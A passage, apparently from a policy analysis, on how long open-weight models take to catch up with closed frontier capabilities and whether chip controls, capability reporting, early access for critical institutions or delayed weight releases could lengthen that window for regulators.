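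A rule that binds a few American companies can control a new capability only while no one else has it. If regulators need a year to write the rule after the capability appears, the four to seven months before open models catch up is too short, and holding the weights for two more weeks adds too little time to help. Lambert calls the gap a "natural buffer", but warns that three, six and nine months are all very short timelines. He thinks heavy restrictions on open models would make people feel safe without delaying the risk for long.

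Supporters of chip controls can answer that governments could widen the present gap. McGuire wants Washington to close the loopholes in its controls, which he believes could extend the American lead from months to years. This would affect the catching-up stage, by far the longest of the four. But it would take time to work, because Chinese labs already have chips and can improve existing base models. Epoch AI considers the long-term effect hard to predict.

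Before a capability arrives, a government could also require closed labs to report dangerous abilities during training, and decide which hospitals, power companies and software maintainers will get early access. Both measures would lengthen the useful period without cooperation from Chinese labs. A required wait between a model's launch and the release of its weights would need cooperation from the lab or from Beijing, and would have added at most a few weeks to the periods measured in 2026.
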